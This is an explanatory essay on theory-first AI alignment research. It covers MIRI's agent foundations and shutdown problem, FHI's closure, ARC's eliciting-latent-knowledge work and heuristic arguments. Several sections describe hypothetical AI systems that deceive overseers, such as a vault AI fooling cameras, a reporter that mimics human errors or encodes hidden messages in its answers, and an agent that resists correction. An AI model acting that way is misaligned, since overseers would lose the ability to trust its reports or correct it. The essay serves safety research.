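# Where theory-first AI alignment research continued after 2022, and by what standards

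## Theory-first alignment research and the institutions that housed it before 2024

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue goals that people would endorse. This becomes harder as systems become more capable. A person can check the work of a program that sorts mail, but a system that is better than people at planning and science may reach its stated goal in ways nobody intended, and its operators may be unable to tell. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen problems that one older view of the field treats as central. For example, human values are hard to specify, and goals that a system learns in training may not carry over to new situations. By the review's count, 26 research agendas bear on the danger that a superintelligence fools its human supervisors, but only six on corrigibility, the property of accepting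 correction and shutdown.

Theory-first alignment research seeks a formal or conceptual account of why a method would work before anyone relies on experiments with current models. Much other alignment research is experimental, meaning that researchers train or probe a current model, apply a technique and see whether the model behaves better. Theory-first researchers worry that experiments on systems people can still supervise may reveal little about systems beyond human supervision.

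Such programmes can also be compared by their success criterion and their standing. A programme's success criterion is what its researchers would accept as a solution to its alignment problem, or to its part of that problem. Its standing is its money, staff, publications and institutional backing, and its influence on other researchers and on the companies that build AI. A programme can have an exacting criterion and hardly any standing, or the reverse.

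Until the early 2020s, people associated theory-first work mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University supplied many of the arguments that made the work seem necessary. By mid-2024, FHI had closed and MIRI had parted with its main theory team.

### What MIRI demanded

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and optimisation are. The aim was to make alignment a problem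 that researchers could state and then solve.

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced the programme in December 2014, with six supporting papers. The main document is Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which MIRI gave that title only in 2016. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divide the research into three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct the inevitable mistakes in early versions. Besides a system that appears to meet these requirements, they want a solid formal understanding of why anyone should be confident in it.

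Soares and Fallenstein argue that extensive testing, plus a gut feeling that the system will go on working, is not enough. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects candidate designs) to make an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If Bird and Layzell had run the search on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would not have found this solution or learned that it was possible. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligent planner to find far stranger shortcuts, with far worse consequences when they go wrong.

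The formal understanding they ask for includes an exact description of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why this particular, practical system should be expected to solve it. They concede that the explanation has to wait until people have designs for smarter-than-human systems, but say work on the description can begin at once.

Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess to illustrate the kind of theoretical foundation they wanted for general intelligence before generally intelligent systems existed. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move follows with necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of all possible continuations and works back from the outcomes. The full tree is too large to search, but a programmer who knows about trees and backtracking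 can say what a practical chess program approximates and give a reason for trusting one of its shortcuts. Without those concepts, confidence in a shortcut would be hard to justify.

Much of MIRI's work dealt with agents that nobody could build, because MIRI picked its open problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example with lots of computing power and very simple goals. Suppose that an agent's only goal is to fill its surroundings with diamond. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could write down what this agent should do. The best existing formalism, due to Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, scores an agent by a reward that depends on what the agent observes. An agent that scores very well is likely to take control of its own observations and ignore diamond. If the programmer instead defines diamond by the arrangement of its atoms,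 the agent's model of the world may end up describing quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, and something then has to locate "diamond" in the new description. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. The formalism also puts the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by a channel for inputs and outputs, while a real machine is part of the world it reasons about.

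Another of their problems concerns decisions. Two copies of the same deterministic program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program that reasons only about causes holds its opponent's move fixed and defects. But the copies cannot make different moves, so the real choice is between joint cooperation and joint defection. To choose correctly, the program needs an account of what would follow if a deterministic algorithm returned an output it does not in fact return. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory one, and it would also have to cover opponents that run the same algorithm in a different programming language or act the same way only 98% of the time.

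The agenda also covers correction by humans. The shutdown problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Adding a penalty for deception does not help much, because the agent still gains by resisting modification in any way that the definition of "deception" fails to cover. The aim was to find a form of reasoning in which the incentive to resist never arises. Soares and Fallenstein reported only a partial solution.

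The clearest case of progress on such a problem is logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) presented in *Logical Induction* as a partial solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory deals with uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin will land, but not with uncertainty about what a known calculation will yield. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and by the laws of probability, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, but no real reasoner is that sure before doing the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 50% on day n means that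 anyone may buy or sell the share that day for 50 cents. A reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (a standard measure of efficiency) earns unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

Under this condition, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" has to settle near 10%, unless there is some efficient way to predict the digits. If the market went on charging 30 cents, a trader could sell the share for digit after digit and keep an average of about 20 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other results from the same condition. Logical inductors pick up patterns among mathematical truths long before they could check the individual cases. They arrive at accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and they come to treat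 their future beliefs as more reliable than their present ones. An algorithm can meet the condition, whereas an earlier and otherwise attractive proposal from Hutter and others has no computable approximation.

The result is a weak guide to building anything, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their account theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. The algorithm wastes resources and does not make decisions. Its good properties hold only in the limit of unlimited time or asymptotically, with poor bounds on how soon they set in. In the chess analogy, they had found something like Shannon's tree for one component of reasoning. The other half of formal understanding is showing that a practical system approximates the algorithm. Nobody had yet done this, and it is the half that bears on whether a given machine is safe.

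### Where "provable Friendliness" fits

People often summarize MIRI's demand as "provable Friendliness", meaning that the builders of a powerful AI must have a mathematical proof that it will be good before they switch it on. One part of MIRI's agenda does resemble this.

Humans may build an AI that designs a smarter successor or rewrites itself. The outcome would then depend on how well the original AI reasons about the new version. It could not check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. They suggest that, because the stakes are so high, an AI might need something close to formal verification before it makes such a change, much as engineers use formal logic for autopilot software. They therefore study the problem first in formal logic,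 where a theorem poses an obstacle.

Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and is considering building a successor that does the same with the same axioms. To approve the plan, the agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, so a successor that reasons the same way will reach true conclusions. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness. The agent can therefore vouch for successors that rely on weaker axioms, but not for those that share its own. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle, and by 2014 its researchers had partial solutions in toy models.

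This part of the agenda does involve proofs about safety, but the machine does the proving, and it proves that a successor will keep to some goal, which might be a bad one. The rest of the agenda fits the phrase poorly. Soares and Fallenstein assume that programmers will make errors, and devote a third of their problem to designs that tolerate them; a proof of Friendliness would have made that work unnecessary. They think that writing out human intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible", so the system has to learn values from data, with the usual hazards of learning. A system trained on scenes of happy people might infer that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and produce many animatronic figures. A theorem about the learning procedure would not show whether the data were good enough. The agenda also leaves out program verification, the established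 discipline of proving software correct, mainly because many other researchers already work on it.

MIRI wanted an understanding of agency good enough to explain why a design would be safe. It usually used proofs to test whether it understood an idealised piece of the problem, and never intended them to collectively certify that a finished machine was safe.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, and brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that AI was only one of FHI's interests for some years. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*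 (2014), a bestseller. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, while Bostrom was writing it.

Its most lasting contribution to theory-first work was probably the argument that such work was needed. Bostrom and Armstrong gave academic form to two claims that had been circulating informally. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation. Soares and Fallenstein open their agenda with both ideas and cite *Superintelligence* repeatedly. If either claim were badly wrong, there would be much less reason to demand assurance in advance.

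The two institutes also shared technical work. In 2010, Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", a way of making an agent neutral about whether its goals change, which is the partial solution to the shutdown problem that Soares and Fallenstein mention. He also co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky. He worked with various co-authors on how to confine an AI that only answers questions and how to build agents that people can safely interrupt. His colleagues at FHI studied how to infer human values from behaviour.

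Unlike MIRI, which had a research agenda, FHI had a method for choosing topics. In its first progress report, in 2006, Bostrom described the research as "opportunistic", meaning that it went wherever analysis looked possible and new insight would be most useful. Researchers were to show that progress on a neglected question was possible, attract others to it and move on. FHI therefore had room for people who rejected MIRI's starting point. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that there is often little need for an AI that acts as an agent with goals, and that a collection of specialised AI services could supply many of the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the dangers. If he is right, a theory of idealised agents may describe the wrong kind of system. From 2017 FHI also ran a programme on the governance of AI, on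 the view that a technical solution would not help if developers failed to adopt it. The programme became FHI's largest team, then left the university in 2021 and continued independently.

FHI as an institute never committed to one account of what would count as solving alignment. It gave theorists offices, colleagues and, unlike MIRI, the backing of a famous university.

### How both homes closed

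By its own account, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed for reasons that had little to do with the merits of its research. According to Sandberg, its fast, informal way of working fitted badly with the rules of its parent body, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The Faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020, and researchers gradually left. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Sandberg, a long-standing member, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and the Faculty might well give different reasons.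 In the closing statement, FHI also took some comfort in the fact that AI laboratories, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue questions that had once depended on a small part of one philosophy department.

MIRI made the decision itself, based on its judgement of the research's prospects. Agent foundations had stopped being its top priority years earlier. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI focused mainly on new, engineering-heavy directions, and in December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was referring to the newer work, though people sometimes take the remark as a verdict on agent foundations. The agent foundations team continued at the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

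In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a strategy statement saying that MIRI now thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research, including its own, would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon still promised to continue the alignment research and expand the research team.

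The promise lasted about five months for agent foundations. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the team, which included Scott Garrabrant, first author on *Logical Induction*, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but both increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in the time available. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, and decided against both. The newsletter praised the team's work as "stellar". Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" his team and that he was out of a job.

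MIRI stopped employing and housing researchers on the programme it had founded, but it did not give up alignment research altogether. In December 2024 it wrote that it still supported some, but that the field had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster (MIRI 2024). It stepped back because it judged that there was too little time, and no one there claimed to have shown that the programme's problems were insoluble or irrelevant.

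### Four questions for comparing success criteria

Several groups now make demands that sound like MIRI's. Asking four questions of each group helps show whether the demands are the same.

1. Over which cases must the method hold? The strictest answer is a worst-case criterion, under which a method counts as adequate only if nobody can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. A weaker answer might ask for good behaviour on average, or within some stated range of conditions.
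2. What kind of evidence counts? It could be a proof, an argument that falls short of proof, a measurement, or some mixture of these.
3. Must confidence come before training? A priori confidence is justified confidence that a system will be safe, held before anyone trains it. A less demanding programme might train the system first and examine it before release.
4. Must the method be competitive with ordinary machine learning? Competitiveness is the requirement that an aligned system cost little more, and perform little worse, than an unaligned one that developers could build in the usual way.

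MIRI wanted its methods to cover a very broad range of cases. Soares and Fallenstein want agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned, and they look for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would raise, whatever its design. They treat one good counterexample as serious evidence against a proposal. For example, they use the game between two copies of an agent to argue against purely causal reasoning, and the agent that deceives within the letter of the rules to argue against penalty terms. This is close to a worst-case criterion, but they never say that a finished method must meet one.

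Theory-first researchers wanted evidence in the form of an explanation, stated mathematically as far as possible. They welcomed tests but did not consider them sufficient. They counted a theorem about an idealised agent as progress in stating the problem, which is far short of evidence that an actual system is safe.

In MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein want the problem described well before anyone makes design decisions about smarter-than-human systems. The argument that a particular system solves the problem has to wait for practical designs, and they do not specify whether it must be complete before training starts or only before people rely on the trained system. They write mostly about agents that people design, and they discuss training mainly as the way an agent would learn values. Full a priori confidence is therefore a natural reading of MIRI's demand, but it is slightly stronger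 than what the agenda states.

Soares and Fallenstein did not require aligned systems to be competitive, meaning as cheap or as capable as the alternative. They believed that an aligned system has theoretical prerequisites beyond those of a misaligned one, and they saw a danger that somebody would build powerful AI long before the tools to use it safely existed, so they wanted to start the work early. The systems they had in mind need not have come out of machine learning. MIRI moved somewhat nearer to current practice with a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked which design principles could keep increasingly capable learning systems aligned with their operators' interests. That question did not include a requirement that the aligned version cost no more than the ordinary one.

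## Eliciting latent knowledge: a criterion that must hold in the worst case

At his research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano explicitly required an alignment method to hold in the worst case and also be competitive, which MIRI had not done. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applied both requirements to the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people cannot check the answer.

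Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) leaves out much of what MIRI studied. Christiano and colleagues set aside the complexity of human values, the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility", and decision theory. They think it is hard to say what a solution to those problems should look like until a concrete situation calls for one. They also suspect that ELK, though narrow, contains much of the real difficulty of alignment.

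### The vault and the diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from thieves. Its many sensors and mechanical devices are too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI operates them. The AI's main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People rate examples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

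The footage can look fine even when the diamond is gone. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a few of these might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. Nothing in the search rules them out. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on people adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

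To predict what the camera would show after the tampering, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. If people could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language.

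The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer. In training, a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is blatant, and people label each case confidently. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly in cases that people cannot judge.

To see how this might fail, suppose the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. A reasoner can use the net to calculate how likely each value of a variable is, given the evidence. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

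One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and sets the human's variable to match. Another, the human simulator, uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

If a thief walks out with the diamond in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator still answers that it is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe, because a person watching would think so. The training data contain only cases that people judge correctly, so the two reporters score the same on every training question. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistake. If training produces the human simulator, the AI's search will again favour plans that fool people.

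### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a game between a builder, who wants a method that works, and a breaker, who wants to show that it can fail. A round goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training on questions that people can answer.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail. In the vault, the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
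3. The builder names the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case, here the direct translator.
4. The breaker names a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead, here the human simulator.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is incoherent, or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the argument works, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

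Most moves are informal, but each side must be able to make its move more precise if the other asks. The game can end with a strategy that looks sound in theory and is ready for testing, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes ELK look impossible.

To defeat a proposal, a breaker needs a clear case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows a better one. More formally, the builder starts with an ordinary model M, trained on some task by minimising a loss L, a measure of error. A solution is a modified model M⁺ that takes about the same resources to train, runs about as fast and does the original task about as well, so that L(M⁺) is close to L(M). When asked a question, M⁺ must never give an answer A if it unambiguously knows that another answer A′ is better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of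 "knows", but they think they can manage without one as long as every proposal fails in cases where the model's knowledge is not in dispute.

### Proposals and counterexamples

The builder's early proposals try to improve the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the human observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough human, one who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels in training but fails later, when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

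AI assistants might fill such gaps by running experiments and explaining the results to people. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest. The breaker then objects that gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce error, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computing power than anything resembling science would need. A model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing power to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Assistants that could teach people everything the predictor has learned might therefore need far more computing power than the predictor did. This counts as a failure only because a solution must be competitive.

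The builder can try to close the gap with imitative generalisation, a speculative method that searches directly for the changes to the human's Bayes net that would best help people predict the footage. But the best net might have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage and still be unable to say where the diamond was. This is the ontology identification problem, which Soares and Fallenstein had illustrated with an agent whose goal is to make diamond. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers had raised similar problems over the previous decade, and claim only to discuss the problem more precisely.

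The remaining proposals leave the data alone and penalise some feature of the bad reporter. Training then minimises a sum:

question-answering loss + penalty

Both reporters have the same loss on the training questions, so training favours whichever has the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only while the translator is simpler than the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the simulator's complexity, h, is fixed because it depends only on the human's net, while the translator's complexity, t, can grow with the predictor. The dictionary may be short if the predictor reasons about solid objects, but it gets longer if the predictor reasons about molecules, atoms or fields. There is no obvious upper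 bound on t, so it could exceed h. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not very realistic, since the physical world has only finite complexity, but they expect other mismatches between concepts to have the same effect.

A penalty on computation time seems to have the same problem. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, a translator that has to consult many of them will be slow. But the builder has a better reply this time. The predictor has already done the hard reasoning, so the translator can look up the results, while the human simulator has to redo the reasoning in the human's net. The breaker answers that the training questions may never require hard reasoning. An encrypted message would be too hard for both the human simulator and the translator, so it would give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging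 than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever set of questions that the translator could answer with less computation than the human simulator.

Another idea uses the order in which the predictor computes its results. It computes the predicted footage last. The human simulator needs that footage, while the translator can use earlier results, so the builder penalises reporters that depend on late results. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later takes it. After the rigging, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute whether the diamond will be stolen, so a reporter can avoid the penalty by answering "safe" from the earlier result.

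People could also compare the reporter's answers across many situations. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could have spotted it would be suspicious. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they say their argument is far from conclusive, because cheating might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

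### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to submit proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving ELK, but it had to withstand every counterexample ARC had already published, so that breaking it would require a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea was hard enough to break or promising enough.

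*ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists awards totalling $70,000 to eight of the 25 people who had submitted 30 proposals. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the maximum prize of $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches that its researchers had already considered.

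Several winning entries proposed training a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The human simulator's answers should be less useful for this, since they leave out what the predictor knows and people do not. But a dishonest reporter can smuggle information to the second AI in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions that people cannot settle. The better entries restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. ARC's breaker then imagined a reporter that encodes information in its answers about harmless-looking details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. People also cannot check whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

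In the discussion of the results, Mark Xu, a co-author of the original report, wrote that ARC had mostly ruled out solving the problem with a simple trick. He thought a full worst-case solution still had maybe a one-in-three chance.

### What the worst-case criterion requires

Christiano sets out the general criterion in *My research methodology*. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. A training method meets his criterion if nobody can tell a plausible story in which the method produces such an AI or is uncompetitive. The story must remain coherent as people fill in the details, without contradicting anything they know about the world, but it can be unlikely.

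This rules out some stories. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level, then realised that it would have to simulate the computer it was running on, which is impossible. He then found that a less extreme version, in which the AI reasons about only some things at an unfamiliar level, avoided the contradiction and still caused the same problem.

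When a method meets the criterion, the evidence for its safety is that people have tried hard to describe a failure and could not. This is weaker than a proof, which would show that no failure can happen under stated assumptions, because a better breaker might still find one. Christiano does not expect a literal proof. At best he expects convincing arguments, backed by some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure. He compares this to early cryptography, in which researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had exact definitions of security. He also points out that the comparison is limited, because a theorist can completely specify a hard case for an ordinary algorithm but not a story about the world.

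One reader of the essay suggested that MIRI asks for something stricter: a positive argument that a scheme will not fail, built from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Christiano replied that he saw this as a more distant stopping point for the same method, and that he expected experiments to take over from theory before then. He does not ask for complete a priori confidence either. A scheme that looks good in theory still needs code, data and measurements of its cost, and he expects this applied work to be much larger than the theoretical work even if the theory succeeds.

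The breaker's job also differs from adversarial testing, in which testers look for inputs that make an existing model misbehave. The breaker attacks a training method and can choose how the resulting model works internally, even making it more capable than any existing model. Adversarial testing also depends on testers recognising bad behaviour when it happens, which is hard in the vault example because the dangerous plans look fine.

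Other researchers have studied ELK experimentally. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, describes one such project in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which notes that the usual way to find out what a model has learned is to ask it in some form. A common alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether a statement is true. Researchers score the probe against answers they already have. A high score is good evidence that the model represents those facts in a readable form. But it doesn't show whether the probe would follow the truth or human opinion where the two differ and nobody has the answers, because either kind of probe could get the same score.

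### Does failure in an imagined world matter?

Many people object that the breaker's worlds are too strange. A real neural network is unlikely to reason with one tidy Bayes net or to simulate physics from the bottom up, so a method could fail in those worlds and still work well in practice.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier than the simple cases. But he expects powerful ones to take many steps that resemble those cases, such as logical deduction or updating on evidence, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning will succeed on complicated reasoning. He has not seen an alignment scheme that works because a model is messy. Although a bigger, messier model is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, they are less likely to understand every part of it. If a method handles the simple cases, the breaker can move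 on to complicated ones where it might fail.

This is a good reason to treat failure in a simple case as a warning, but a weaker reason to reject every method that fails in one. Networks trained by gradient descent might share some helpful tendency, such as forming concepts much like ours, and a method that relied on it could be safe in practice and still fail the criterion. Christiano would rather not depend on such a tendency. In the ELK report, he and his colleagues worry that a method which works on AI at roughly human level could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. If no method survives a certain kind of story, however, he may add an explicit assumption about the world that excludes it, so how demanding the criterion is depends partly on which assumptions he is willing to add.

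The competitiveness requirement also excludes some practical methods. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one participant suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in concepts that people can understand. Another replied that this might work if it reduced performance only slightly and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous version, but that ARC was not looking for that kind of solution.

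A commenter on the contest results went further and called the insistence on the worst case a mistake. Training data generally fit many different models, so choosing the right one requires an assumption about the model's structure, and the commenter argued that no such assumption can hold for every possible model. Xu had already written that ARC would probably not relax the problem until it found a counterexample that seemed to show why the original version was impossible. That policy is reasonable if a worst-case solution has a fair chance of existing. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a general alignment method that appears to meet the criterion. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments mattered, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to continue at the same time.

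The ELK report had also suggested exploiting the fact that the two reporters might give consistent answers for different reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then studied how to formalise explanations of a model's behaviour, a problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. Its more recent work tests methods for this by estimating how neural networks behave.

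## Heuristic arguments: explaining a neural network without a proof

The two reporters in the vault example give the same answer to every question people can check, but for different reasons, so ARC began to look for explanations of a model's behaviour. Suppose its researchers knew that the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is still there. If a new plan led to the same picture but that explanation did not account for it, something else would be producing the picture, and people could reject the plan without working out what. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection.

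The method would start from situations that people trust and find an explanation of why the model's outputs look good in them. On each new input, it would check whether that explanation still covers the output and raise an alarm if it does not. ARC wants to compare how the outputs come about, rather than look for unusual inputs as ordinary anomaly detection does, because a clever theft might involve inputs that look normal and an honest plan might involve very odd ones.

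This approach depends on what counts as an explanation. Some models may have no explanation that people can read, and proofs are hard to find even for simple properties of small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted something in between, an argument that a computer can check but that may turn out to be wrong. ARC described this as trying to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a network.

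### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians already use arguments of this kind. They call them heuristic arguments: quantitative arguments that fall short of proof and that further considerations can revise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, pick out one step that many of them share. If someone has estimates for the probabilities of A and B and knows nothing about how the two are related, the default guess is

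P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and the guess stands until somebody points out a connection.

Their main example, taken from the mathematician Terence Tao, is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. Nobody knows how to calculate directly how often x and x + 2 are both prime. If the two events are independent, the probability is 1/(ln x)², or about one in 190 near one million. Adding these probabilities for all numbers below one million gives about 6,250 pairs.

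But the two events are related. Every prime except 2 is odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2. An odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random, so this doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 lowers it. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the factors for larger primes are even closer to 1. Together the corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

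A proof would have to rule out every other connection between the two events, which is why nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. The heuristic argument accounts only for the connections people have noticed, so it can fail badly when they have missed one. Applied to x and x + 1, the same multiplication predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, with probability 1. Once someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, the probability drops to zero for every pair after 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in such an argument cover only bad luck, not the risk that a new consideration will overturn the argument.

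A heuristic argument also differs from a statistical sample. If a circuit, a fixed network of logical operations, outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, this is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, and often better evidence than a heuristic argument would be. But the sample doesn't explain why, and it would be the same if the circuit were rewritten to be unreadable without changing what it computes. The sample also supports a conclusion about other inputs only on the assumption that they resemble the sampled ones, which would fail for a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises. Sampling is also impractical for very rare events, because it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

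### What a formal version would need

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a similar program, which they call a heuristic estimator, for heuristic arguments. It takes a mathematical quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess at Y's value, G(Y | Π). It does not have to find the arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments it receives.

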